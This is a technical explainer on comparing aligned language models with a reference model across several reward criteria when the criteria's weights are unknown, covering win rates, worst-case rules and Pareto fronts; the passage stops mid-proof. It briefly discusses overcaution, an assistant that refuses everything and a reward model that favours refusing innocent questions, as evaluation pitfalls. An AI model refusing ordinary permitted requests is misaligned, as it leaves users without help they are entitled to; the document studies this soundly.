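# Evaluating aligned language models on several reward criteria when the weights are unknown

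## What it means to compare an aligned model with a reference on several criteria

Alignment is the tuning of a language model after its initial training to give its responses qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. Each of these qualities is a criterion. To find out whether the tuning worked, an evaluator usually gives the tuned model and an earlier model the same prompts and counts how often the tuned model's response is better. When there are several criteria, a response can be better on one and worse on another, so the count depends on how much each criterion matters. Often nobody knows this, because users differ and a developer may be unable to say whether harmlessness should count for twice as much as helpfulness or half as much. The evaluator must then find out whether the tuned model does better than the earlier one under every set of weights that could plausibly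 be right.

### One prompt, two possible winners

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, give an example in which a user asks for an email address. One candidate response refuses and the other supplies the information. The reward model they trained for harmlessness scores the refusal higher, while the one they trained for helpfulness scores the informative response higher.

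Suppose the scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, are these (the numbers are invented):

| Response | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Answer | 0.4 | 0.8 |

With equal weights, the refusal scores 0.55 and the answer scores 0.60, so the answer wins. With a weight of 0.6 on harmlessness and 0.4 on helpfulness, the refusal wins by 0.62 to 0.56. The two responses tie when the harmlessness weight is 6/11, or about 0.55. Two evaluators who agree on all four scores will therefore pick different winners if one sets the harmlessness weight above 6/11 and the other sets it below.

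Conflicts of this kind are common. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes scoring models that were trained mainly for either helpfulness or harmlessness and did much worse than chance on the other. Tanwar and Atanasova's harmlessness models picked the right response 98.7% of the time on test prompts that call for a refusal, but only 5.8% of the time on prompts that call for an answer. *Constitutional AI* (2022) points out that an assistant that replies "I don't know" to everything would be harmless but useless. An evaluation on harmlessness alone could rank that assistant first.

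### Where the scores come from

A reward model takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a number $r(x,y)$. It is usually a language model with an extra output layer that produces the number. The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a person's mark on the better one. The standard way to turn such marks into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which ties the chance that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ to the difference between their scores:

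$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A difference of 0 means an even chance, a difference of 1 means 73%, and a difference of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that this formula gives high probability to the choices people made. The formula is a fairly strong assumption about people. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the formula implies that A beats C about 78% of the time, whether or not real annotators behave that way.

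The formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Adding any number $C(x)$ to all the scores for a prompt therefore leaves the fit to the data unchanged, even if the number differs between prompts. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call this a well-known under-specification. As a result, a score of zero has no meaning on its own, and a response that scores 3 on one prompt need not be better than a response that scores 1 on another.

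The unit of a reward score is also hard to interpret. Under Bradley–Terry, a difference of 1 measures how predictably people choose one response over the other, not how much better that response is. The spread of scores varies with training too. Tanwar and Atanasova trained reward models on helpfulness, on harmlessness and on both together, starting from the same base models. Even where the jointly trained models picked the right response, their scores were closer to zero than those of the single-criterion models. For such reasons, *DARC* (2026), which tests a method for choosing among candidate responses with three reward models, reports only score differences within each reward model, along with counts of wins, ties and losses.

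### The policy, the reference model and the distance between them

The model being evaluated is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that chooses actions. Here, the policy assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Its responses have to be better than those of the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The reference model is often the policy's starting point, a model fine-tuned on good example responses but not yet optimized against any reward model.

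Most alignment methods pursue some version of one objective, which rewards high scores and charges for moving away from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as the policy favours responses that the reference model would seldom produce. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. The penalty matters because the reward model is accurate only on responses like those in its training data. Rafailov and colleagues restate the known solution to this problem, in which the best policy takes the reference model's probabilities, multiplies each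 by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

If a prompt has only two possible responses, equally likely under the reference model, and their scores differ by 2, then with $\beta = 1$ the optimal policy gives the higher-scoring response 88% of the probability, at a KL divergence of 0.33. With $\beta = 4$ it gives that response 62%, at a divergence of 0.03.

Best-of-K achieves a similar result without further training of the language model. It draws K responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest score. The method is crude and requires K times as much generation, but it is a strong baseline. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) reports that it often gets more reward for a given KL divergence than more elaborate methods. Papers commonly give its divergence as $\log K - (K-1)/K$, which is 1.84 for K = 16 and 3.17 for K = 64. Beirami, Agarwal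 and colleagues showed in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that this expression is an upper bound on the divergence, not its exact value.

### How to compute a win rate

A win rate starts from a set of prompts. For each prompt the evaluator draws one response from the policy and one from the reference model, and a judge decides which is better. The judge can be a reward model, in which case the higher score wins, or a language model with instructions for comparing responses, or a person. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the policy's response wins. Written as an expectation, with $y$ from the policy and $y_0$ from the reference model, it is

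$$\text{win rate} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0 \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[P(y \text{ beats } y_0 \mid x)\big].$$

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, give a reason to use this quantity rather than, say, the average score. They require a measure to meet two conditions. For a single prompt with one response on each side, it must increase with the probability that the judge prefers the policy's response. It must also weight each prompt and response by how often it occurs. They prove that only a win rate meets both conditions, up to an increasing transformation of the preference probability inside the expectation. The average score meets them only if the Bradley–Terry assumption holds. Their proof assumes a single preference label for each pair of responses, so it does not cover how to combine the labels from several criteria.

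The win rate depends on how the evaluator counts ties. If the policy wins on 520 of 1,000 prompts, ties on 100 and loses on 380, its win rate is 52% if ties count as losses, 57% if each tie counts as half a win, and 57.8% if the evaluator drops ties. The order of the responses can also sway a language model that acts as judge, so *LRHP* (2024), which used GPT-4 to label wins, losses and ties, had it compare every pair twice, once in each order.

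The choice of judge can matter much more. Suppose a reward model picks the best of K responses from the reference model, then judges that response against a fresh draw from the same reference model. The policy's win rate is K/(K+1) by construction, because each of the K+1 draws is equally likely to score highest. For K = 64 that is 98.5%. *reWordBench* (2025) used best-of-64 and a related training method with a separate language model as the judge, and the win rates against the reference model were between 60% and 80%.

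### The weighted sum and what it can hide

The usual way to combine criteria is a weighted sum. If $r_g(x,y)$ is the score on criterion $g$, and there are $G$ criteria, the combined score is

$$\sum_{g=1}^{G} w_g\, r_g(x,y), \qquad w_g \ge 0, \quad \sum_{g=1}^{G} w_g = 1.$$

A list of numbers $w = (w_1, \dots, w_G)$ that meets these conditions is a weighting, and the set of all weightings is the simplex. For two criteria, the simplex is a line segment, with "only helpfulness" at one end and "only harmlessness" at the other. For three, it is a triangle, and each corner puts all the weight on one criterion.

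A weighted sum lets a gain on one criterion offset a loss on another. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. One response beats a reference response 90% of the time on each of two criteria. Another beats it 99% of the time on one criterion but only 45% of the time on the other. If we convert these win rates to Bradley–Terry scores and add them, the two responses have the same total.

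The same thing happens across a whole test set. Imagine two successive versions of a policy, each compared with the same reference model on 100 prompts. Version 1 scores 0.1 higher than the reference model on both criteria for 60 prompts and 0.1 lower on both for the other 40. Version 2 behaves as follows:

- On 40 prompts it gains 0.2 in helpfulness and 0.1 in harmlessness.
- On another 40 it gains 0.3 in helpfulness and loses 0.1 in harmlessness.
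- On the remaining 20 it loses 0.1 on both.

| Measure, against the reference model | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate on the equally weighted sum | 60% | 80% |
| Average gain in the equally weighted sum | +0.02 | +0.08 |
| Win rate on helpfulness | 60% | 80% |
| Win rate on harmlessness | 60% | 40% |
| Average gain in harmlessness | +0.02 | −0.02 |

Both overall figures improve, but harmlessness goes from better than the reference model to worse. Someone who saw only the top two rows would ship version 2, and that may be the right choice. Version 2 keeps its 80% win rate under every weighting that gives harmlessness less than three quarters of the total, and drops to 40% only above that point. The drop matters if someone could reasonably give harmlessness that much weight, and we can't determine that from the scores alone.

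### From chosen weights to unknown weights

Early research on alignment with several criteria assumed that somebody would supply the weights. The direct approach was to train a separate model for each weighting, but the compute required grows quickly because a small change in the weights can call for a quite different model. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, trained one model per reward from a shared starting point and then averaged the models' parameters in whatever proportions the user wanted. In a news summarization test with two reward models, the averaged models performed about as well as separately trained ones as the proportion varied from 0 to 1. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, left the parameters unchanged and combined the models' predictions for each next token, raising each model's probability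 to the power of its weight and multiplying the results. With three equally weighted criteria, they reported an overall reward 12.8% higher than with parameter averaging. More recently, *Swiss-Knife* (2026) treats the weights as coordinates for moving among the best available trade-offs.

All of these methods can serve any weighting, but none of them helps a developer who does not know which one to ask for. Yoon, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Best-of-K Decoding of Language Models for Pluralistic Alignment*, took that ignorance as their starting point. In a workshop paper they argued that it is often hard to know how much a user or a group would weigh one criterion over another, and proposed to maximize the worst criterion instead. The link between unknown weights and the worst criterion is a short piece of arithmetic. A weighted average can never fall below its smallest term,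 and it reaches that term when all the weight sits there, so

$$\min_{w} \sum_{g} w_g\, r_g(x,y) = \min_{g}\, r_g(x,y).$$

A system can therefore guard against every weighting by picking the response whose lowest score is highest. In the email example, the refusal's lowest score is 0.2 and the answer's is 0.4. A third response, which points the user to a public contact form and scores 0.7 on harmlessness and 0.6 on helpfulness, would beat both. Yoon and colleagues tested their objective with best-of-K.

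An overlapping team applied the idea during generation in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Their method recomputes the least favourable weights as the model generates each response. They also reported a "worst-case win rate", the share of prompts on which the lowest criterion score of the policy's response exceeds the lowest criterion score of the reference model's response. The phrase has other reasonable meanings, which can give very different numbers on the same data.

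### The choices an evaluator has to make

1. Which weightings are plausible. Version 2 above passes or fails on whether harmlessness could deserve more than three quarters of the weight.
2. Which formula to use for the worst case, given that the minimum can run over criteria or over weightings, and inside each prompt or across all of them.
3. How to put the scores on a common scale, if the formula sets a helpfulness score against a harmlessness score, and which reference model is worth beating.
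4. Whether the reward model that shaped the policy may also judge it.
5. Which other judges to add, how to combine their verdicts, and how to check them against people.
6. How many prompts to use and how to compute the error bars. The lowest of several noisy win rates tends to come out lower than the true lowest one.
7. What to claim from the final number, and what to ask of someone else's.

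## Stating what is unknown about the weights

An evaluator who does not know the weights has two decisions to make before comparing any models: which weightings are possible, and how to get from the results under all of them to a verdict. Either decision can change the winner. Suppose policies P and Q have these mean scores over a test set (the numbers are invented, and assume for now that a point of helpfulness is comparable with a point of harmlessness):

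| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 4 |
| Q | 6 | 5 |

If helpfulness has weight $w$ and harmlessness has weight $1 - w$, P's weighted score is $4 + 4w$ and Q's is $5 + w$. The scores are equal at $w = 1/3$. P scores higher above that weight and Q scores higher below it, so neither is better under every weighting.

### Whose weights are unknown

In the simplest case, a single user or client has definite priorities that the developer has not learned, so only one weighting is right. A probability distribution over weightings then represents the evaluator's beliefs about those priorities, and better information could narrow it to a single weighting.

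The users of a public chatbot weigh the criteria differently, so the distribution over weights describes a population. A survey could estimate this distribution, but no amount of information would reduce it to a single set of weights. One fixed policy has to serve every user, so a low score under some set of weights means a bad result for the users with those weights. The training method MaxMin-RLHF aims to help the worst-served group.

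A steerable model receives the weights at the time of use, so nobody has to guess them. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, began each prompt with a line giving the weights of helpfulness and harmlessness, and trained a single model to respond accordingly. The evaluator still has to measure how well such a model does at each weighting users might request, and some of the arithmetic that works for P and Q fails because the model's responses change with the weights.

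### Checking whether the criteria conflict

Weights matter only where criteria disagree. If one response scores higher than another on every criterion, it wins under every weighting. So, ties aside, changing the weights can change the win rate by at most the share of response pairs on which the criteria disagree. If helpfulness and correctness disagree on 3% of pairs, changing their weights can change the win rate by at most three percentage points.

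Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, measured this kind of disagreement while testing MAESTRO, their method for training steerable models. They used two reward models to score responses from a model that they had fine-tuned on examples but not optimized for any criterion, and counted how often the reward models put a pair of responses in the same order. Unrelated reward models would put 50% of pairs in the same order.

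| Criteria | Prompts | Agreement | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | HH-RLHF (general dialogue) | 26.0% | −0.65 |
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | BeaverTails (harmful requests) | 26.1% | −0.66 |
| Humour and helpfulness | BeaverTails | 35.6% | −0.43 |
| Humour and helpfulness | HH-RLHF | 38.3% | −0.35 |
| Summary quality and faithfulness | Reddit posts | 43.6% | −0.19 |

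The harmlessness and helpfulness reward models disagree on about three quarters of the pairs, so the weights could decide most comparisons. For summaries, agreement near 50% means that the two reward models are almost unrelated, and the weights can still decide many pairs. However, the summaries offered little trade-off between the two rewards. When Lee and colleagues swapped in another summary reward model, with 43.8% agreement, MAESTRO gave nearly identical responses at every weighting, and even models trained separately for each weighting differed only slightly.

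A faulty reward model can cause part of a measured conflict. The harmlessness reward model in this experiment gave high scores to refusals of innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt, but a different harmlessness reward model penalised the same refusals. An evaluator who repeats the test should read some of the pairs on which the criteria disagree. Both responses in a pair should answer the same prompt, since reward scores are not comparable between prompts.

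In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) tested whether a low level of conflict between two criteria means that one model can improve on both. They studied seven pairs of criteria, each made up of helpfulness and one other criterion. Before training, they took two measurements for each pair. The first was the conflict rate, which is the share of labelled response pairs, excluding ties, on which the two criteria favour different responses. The second was the correlation between the two scores across the reference model's responses to 400 prompts. They then trained models at several weightings and checked whether both scores rose above the reference model's.

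| Criterion paired with helpfulness | Conflict rate | Correlation | Both scores improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (HelpSteer) | 2.7% | 0.98 | at every weighting |
| Coherence (HelpSteer) | 6.7% | 0.91 | at every weighting |
| Complexity (HelpSteer) | 20.2% | 0.10 | at 2 of 5 |
| Verbosity, longer is better (HelpSteer) | 22.6% | −0.16 | at one |
| Verbosity, shorter is better (HelpSteer) | 77.4% | 0.16 | at none |
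| Instruction-following (UltraFeedback) | 16.4% | 0.88 | at none |
| Honesty (UltraFeedback) | 18.1% | 0.85 | at none |
| Truthfulness (UltraFeedback) | 19.2% | 0.81 | at none |

The measurements worked well on HelpSteer, a dataset scored by people, and failed on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 scored. Much of the failure seems to have come from long, repetitive responses. Some of the UltraFeedback models averaged about 970 words per response, and over 95% of their responses repeated some four-word sequence. When Tsoi and Dönmez regenerated the responses with a repetition penalty, the honesty and instruction-following models beat the reference model on both criteria at every weighting, though the truthfulness models still fell short on truthfulness. Because the same reward model scored everything and each model was trained only once, these results don't establish whether the criteria are compatible.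 They do suggest checking length and repetition before concluding that two criteria conflict.

### Which weightings are possible

If the criteria conflict, the most cautious choice is to allow every weighting. As with the scores of a single response, the worst case is then the policy's lowest mean score on any criterion, because the least favourable weighting puts all the weight on that criterion. The worst case is 4 for P and 5 for Q, both on harmlessness. Allowing every weighting is probably more pessimistic than anybody intends, because few people who want a chatbot give helpfulness no weight.

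One remedy is a floor, a minimum weight $f$ that every criterion must get. With $G$ criteria, the floors use up $Gf$ of the weight, and the worst case puts what remains on the lowest-scoring criterion:

$$\min_{w_g \ge f}\; \sum_g w_g\, m_g \;=\; Gf\,\bar m + (1 - Gf)\, m_{\min},$$

where $m_g$ is the policy's mean score on criterion $g$, $m_{\min}$ is the lowest of these scores and $\bar m$ is their plain average. Raising the floor moves the worst case from the minimum towards the average. With a floor of 0.2, P's worst case is 4.8 and Q's is 5.2. With a floor of 0.4, P leads by 5.6 to 5.4.

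A cap sets a maximum weight for each criterion. The worst case gives the lowest-scoring criterion as much weight as the cap allows, then the next lowest, and so on until the weights sum to 1. If a policy scores 4, 6 and 8 on three criteria and the cap is 0.5, the worst case is 5, the average of the two lowest scores. In general, a cap of $1/k$ gives the average of the $k$ lowest scores. For two criteria, a cap of 0.8 is the same as a floor of 0.2.

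Some evaluators can rank the criteria by importance but can't assign exact weights. If helpfulness counts at least as much as harmlessness, and harmlessness at least as much as humour, the possible weightings form a smaller triangle with corners at (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). A weighted mean score is linear in the weights, so over any set with straight edges it reaches its lowest value at a corner, and the evaluator need only check these three. The difference between two policies' scores is also linear. Someone who knows only that helpfulness counts at least as much as harmlessness can therefore compare P and Q at $w = 1$, where P leads by 8 to 6, and at $w = 1/2$, where it leads by 6 to 5.5, and conclude that P leads everywhere in between.

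This shortcut works for mean scores but not for win rates, because a small change in the weights can flip the winner on many prompts at once. The evaluator should choose the set of weightings before seeing the scores. It is hard to justify a floor of 0.3 over 0.4 in the abstract, yet raising it from 0.3 to 0.4 is enough to switch the worst-case choice from Q to P.

### From many weightings to one verdict

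**Equal weights.** Giving every criterion the same weight favours P, by 6 to 5.5. This is reasonable when someone designed the criteria to be about equally important and little depends on the result. However, the result depends on how the criteria are divided. If harmlessness is split into "no insults" and "no dangerous instructions", and each policy scores the same on both parts as it did on the whole, P has scores of 8, 4 and 4, and Q has 6, 5 and 5. Both now average 5.33, so P loses its lead even though neither policy has changed.

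**An average over a distribution.** If a survey has found out how users weigh the criteria, an evaluator can average the weighted score over all of them. For a policy whose responses do not depend on the weights, this amounts to less than it seems:

$$\mathbb{E}_w\Big[\sum_g w_g\, m_g\Big] = \sum_g \mathbb{E}[w_g]\, m_g.$$

Averaging a model's score over the whole distribution of weights gives the same result as scoring it at the average weight, so how much users disagree around that average has no effect. Suppose 90% of users give helpfulness a weight of 0.8 and the other 10% give it 0.1. At the average weight of 0.73, P scores higher than Q, 6.92 to 5.73, but for the 10%, Q scores higher, 5.1 to 4.4. Averaging is reasonable if gains to some users can make up for losses to others, which people may dispute.

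The **maximin** rule picks the policy whose lowest score is highest, which here is Q. *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* credits it to the statistician Abraham Wald, who adapted it from game theory by treating the unknown state of the world as an opponent. The standard source is Wald (1950), *Statistical Decision Functions*. Maximin makes most sense when a high score on one criterion can't make up for a low score on another. Otherwise it can give up a lot for a small gain. If P scored 10 on helpfulness and Q scored 5, maximin would still pick Q, giving up five points of helpfulness for one of harmlessness. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics and argued that careful reasoning leads to personal probabilities. On that view, an evaluator with any opinion about the weights should state it as a distribution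 and average over it.

**Minimax regret.** This rule is named after Savage, and its usually cited source is his *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). At each weighting, a policy's regret is the best score that any candidate achieves minus the policy's own score. The rule picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. P's largest regret is 1, when only harmlessness counts, and Q's is 2, when only helpfulness counts, so the rule picks P. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommend the rule to elected decision-makers who may have to justify their choices afterwards.

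The main objection to minimax regret is that adding a losing candidate can change the result. If we add a policy R that refuses nearly everything and scores 2 on helpfulness and 9 on harmlessness, the best available harmlessness score rises to 9. The largest regrets become 5 for P, 4 for Q and 6 for R, so adding R makes the rule switch to Q, even though it ranks R last. Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) compared rules for choosing under ignorance by the axioms they satisfy. Adding a losing candidate and splitting a criterion are similar tests. Maximin passes both here, but minimax regret fails when R is added, and equal weights fail when harmlessness is split.

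When only a policy and a reference model are compared, no third candidate can affect the regret, and a largest regret of zero means that the policy does at least as well as the reference model under every possible weighting. A higher minimum doesn't establish this. Q has a higher minimum than P but does worse than P at every weighting above one third.

Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis, a method from operations research, draws many weightings at random and calculates the share in which each policy comes first. If every weighting is equally likely, P's share is two thirds. This share is easiest to defend when the distribution of weightings describes real users, because it is then the share of users whom P serves better. However, it counts a narrow win as much as a large one. It also depends on how the criteria are divided. When harmlessness is split into two criteria, a uniform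 distribution gives helpfulness a weight above one third only 4/9 of the time, so P's share falls from 67% to 44%.

**Softened minimums.** Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, is the average over a chosen share of the worst cases. With weightings spread evenly between the two criteria, the average over the worst 10% is 4.2 for P and 5.05 for Q. As the share grows, the result moves from the minimum to the plain average, and the choice switches from Q to P once the share passes two thirds. The worst cases can also be criteria instead of weightings. The average of the $k$ lowest-scoring criteria equals the minimum weighted score when each weight is capped at $1/k$.

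*DARC* uses a smoother formula to combine the scores of three reward models. Applied to criteria, it is

$$-\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\Big(\frac{1}{G}\sum_g e^{-\gamma m_g}\Big) \;=\; \min_w \Big\{ \sum_g w_g\, m_g + \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\mathrm{KL}(w \,\|\, \text{equal weights}) \Big\}.$$

The right-hand side is a worst case over weightings, with a penalty for moving away from equal weights. A small $\gamma$ makes the penalty large and the result close to the average, while a large $\gamma$ gives nearly the minimum. At $\gamma = 1$, P scores 4.68 and Q scores 5.38. P scores higher than Q when $\gamma$ is below about 0.28.

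Softened minimums suit an evaluator who wants protection against bad cases without letting a single extreme weighting determine the result. However, someone has to choose how much to soften the minimum, and that choice can decide the winner. An evaluation should also state whether its worst cases are prompts or weightings. When human raters scored responses in the *DARC* experiments, the average over the worst 10% of prompts was 6.73 for best-of-K and 7.62 for the strongest version of the new method, a larger gain than in the overall mean (7.56 to 8.08). Because these worst cases are prompts, the figures are not evidence about users with unusual weights.

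| Rule | P | Q | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 6 | 5.5 | P |
| Average over the surveyed users | 6.92 | 5.73 | P |
| Minimum | 4 | 5 | Q |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 1 | 2 | P |
| Share of weightings | 67% | 33% | P |
| Worst 10% of weightings | 4.2 | 5.05 | Q |
| Entropic formula, γ = 1 | 4.68 | 5.38 | Q |

Counting the rows that favor each policy would be a mistake because the rules address different questions. With two criteria, the evaluator can report that P is better when the helpfulness weight is above one third. With more criteria, there is no single crossing point, but the evaluator can report the scores on each criterion and the differences between the policies at the corners of the plausible set. To claim that a policy is better under every plausible weighting, the evaluator needs a positive difference at every corner, not just a high average or a large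 share of weightings in its favor.

### Models that receive the weights as input

A steerable model's mean scores change with the weighting, so its lowest weighted score may occur when the criteria are mixed. Suppose one behaves like P when the user asks only for helpfulness, like R when the user asks only for harmlessness, and like Q when the user asks for both equally. Its weighted scores are 8, 9 and 5.5 respectively, so it does worst at equal weights. Lee and colleagues report the same pattern in MAESTRO, which scored far higher at the two extremes than near equal weights. Evaluators therefore test a grid of weightings. In steps of 0.1, a grid has 11 weightings for two criteria, 66 for three and 1,001 for five. Gupta and colleagues used the 11-point grid, and Lee and colleagues used 11 points for two criteria and 13 for three.

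Evaluators usually plot the mean scores at every weighting on the grid. The points that no other point equals or beats on all criteria form the Pareto front, where improving one criterion means giving up some of another. This plot suits a steerable model because its users choose their own place on the front. If one model's front lies entirely outside another's, the outer front has a better point for every point on the inner one, and the evaluator can conclude this without knowing the weights.

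But fronts often cross, and papers then compare their hypervolumes. With two criteria, the hypervolume is the area between the front and a fixed point below it. Measured from (0, 0), P alone covers 8 × 4 = 32. Q then adds 6 and R adds 8, for a total of 46.

The choice of fixed point can change whether P or Q is ahead. From (0, 0), P alone covers an area of 32 and Q alone covers 30. From (0, 2), P covers 16 and Q covers 18, so Q is ahead. Lee and colleagues placed their fixed point a little below the lowest score of any method in the comparison, so including one very poor method could change the order of the others.

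Hypervolume also doesn't measure whether the model follows the weights. Suppose the imaginary model produced R when asked for helpfulness and P when asked for harmlessness. The plotted points and the hypervolume would be the same, but the weighted scores at the two extremes would be 2 and 4 instead of 8 and 9. Even without this swap, a point on the front may not be the best choice at any weighting. Q is on the front because no other point beats it on both criteria, but at every weighting either P or R has a higher weighted score. At equal weights, for example, users get a score of 5.5 from a model that could have given them 6.

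To catch such problems, Lee and colleagues also report the weighted score at the weights requested, both as an average over the grid and at the worst-served weighting. In their summarization test of five methods, each measure had a different winner:

| Method | Hypervolume | Average weighted score | Lowest weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 1.478 | 0.604 | −0.282 |
| Bone Soups (averages the parameters of several models) | 1.470 | 0.645 | −0.184 |
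| Panacea (builds the weights into the model's layers) | 0.790 | 0.670 | −0.618 |

MAESTRO's lead in hypervolume is well within the variation between training runs. On BeaverTails it led on all three measures, and by a wide margin at the worst-served weighting (0.760 against 0.407 for the next best on harmlessness and helpfulness). Its training method is designed to improve that worst case by continually shifting practice towards the weightings that the model currently serves worst, whereas Gupta and colleagues drew weightings from a distribution that stayed fixed throughout training. Lee and colleagues prove that training on an average can lower the score where the model is weakest. If a change gains one point at 95% of weightings and loses one point at the 5% where the model was already weakest, the average rises by 0.9 while the lowest score falls by 1.

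They also report the gap between the best-served and worst-served weightings, but caution that a model can achieve a small gap by ignoring the weights. For example, a policy with fixed responses that scores 6 on both criteria has no gap. If this policy were the reference model, the imaginary steerable model would beat it on hypervolume, 46 to 36, and at both extreme weightings, but would lose to it at equal weights, 5.5 to 6. An evaluator would find that loss only by comparing the two models' weighted scores at each point on the grid.

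## Choosing a formula for the worst-case win rate

For mean scores, the worst case over all weightings is the lowest mean on any one criterion. The same is not true of win rates, so "worst-case win rate" can mean several calculations. The evaluator can take the minimum over criteria or over weightings, either once for the whole test set or separately for each prompt. On the five prompts below, the results range from 20% to 100%.

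### Five formulas

Suppose the test set has $n$ prompts. On prompt $i$, the policy's response is $y_i$ and the reference model's response is $y_i^0$. The difference between their scores on criterion $g$ is

$$d_{ig} = r_g(x_i, y_i) - r_g(x_i, y_i^0),$$

and a positive difference means that the policy's response is better on that criterion. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false, so the sums below count prompts. The inequalities are strict, which means that ties count as losses.

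The **prompt-level minimum win rate** (A) is the measure that Son and colleagues reported, which compares the lowest score of each response, whichever criterion that falls on:

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\Big[\min_g r_g(x_i,y_i) > \min_g r_g(x_i,y_i^0)\Big].$$

The **worst-criterion win rate** (B) is the lowest of the ordinary win rates on the separate criteria:

$$B = \min_g \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[d_{ig} > 0\big].$$

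The **worst-weighting win rate** (C) applies a single weighting to every prompt, counts the wins, and takes the minimum over all weightings in the plausible set $W$:

$$C = \min_{w \in W} \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\Big[\sum_g w_g\, d_{ig} > 0\Big].$$

The **all-criteria win rate** (D) counts only the prompts on which the policy's response is better on every criterion:

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[d_{ig} > 0 \text{ for every } g\big].$$

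The **worst mean margin** (E) is in score points. It is the lowest average difference on any criterion:

$$E = \min_g \frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_{ig}.$$

### The same five prompts under each formula

The scores in this invented example are (helpfulness, harmlessness), and a point of one is worth a point of the other.

| Prompt | Reference | Policy | Difference | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 8) | (3, 5) | (+1, −3) | 2 → 3 |
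| 2 | (8, 2) | (5, 3) | (−3, +1) | 2 → 3 |
| 3 | (1, 6) | (2, 3) | (+1, −3) | 1 → 2 |
| 4 | (7, 1) | (4, 2) | (−3, +1) | 1 → 2 |
| 5 | (4, 4) | (5, 5) | (+1, +1) | 4 → 5 |

The lowest score rises by one point on every prompt, so A is 100%. The policy is more helpful on prompts 1, 3 and 5 and more harmless on prompts 2, 4 and 5, so its win rate is 60% on each criterion and B is 60%. It improves on both criteria only on prompt 5, so D is 20%.

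To find C, we need the win rate at every helpfulness weight $w$. On prompts 1 and 3 the weighted difference is $w - 3(1-w) = 4w - 3$, which is positive only if $w$ is above 3/4. On prompts 2 and 4 it is $1 - 4w$, which is positive only if $w$ is below 1/4.

| Helpfulness weight | Prompts won | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | 2, 4, 5 | 60% |
| From 1/4 to 3/4 | 5 | 20% |
| Above 3/4 | 1, 3, 5 | 60% |

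C is therefore 20%. At equal weights the policy loses on four out of five prompts, because on each it gains one point on the criterion where the reference model was weak and loses three on the criterion where the reference model was strong. Users who care about both criteria get the worst result, and B does not capture this because it covers only users who care about one criterion and ignore the other.

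The average difference is −0.6 on both criteria, so E is −0.6, and the policy's mean score is 0.6 lower at every weighting. Someone who read only A would report that this policy wins at every weighting.

### Why the results come out in this order

It helps to imagine an opponent who chooses weights to make the policy look bad. Under B, the opponent has to pick one criterion and use it for the whole test set. C allows any weighting, still fixed for all prompts. D is what remains when the opponent may pick a new weighting for each prompt. If the policy's response is worse or level on even one criterion, the opponent puts all the weight there, so the policy keeps only the prompts on which it is better on everything. More freedom for the opponent can only lower the result, so

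$$D \le C \le B.$$

The proof takes two steps:

- If every $d_{ig}$ is positive, then $\sum_g w_g d_{ig}$ is positive for every weighting. Each prompt that counts towards D is therefore a win at the worst weighting too, so $D \le C$.
- Putting all the weight on one criterion is itself a weighting. The minimum over all weightings therefore includes the win rate on each separate criterion, so $C \le B$.

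The second step requires that the plausible set $W$ include those one-criterion weightings. If every weight has a positive minimum, $W$ excludes them, and C can exceed B. Version 2 of the policy in the opening section won 40% of prompts when harmlessness had all the weight, but 80% whenever it had less than three quarters. With a minimum weight of 0.3 for each criterion, its C is 80% and its B is 40%.

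D is also at most A. Suppose the policy's response is better on every criterion, and let $h$ be the criterion on which it scores lowest. Then

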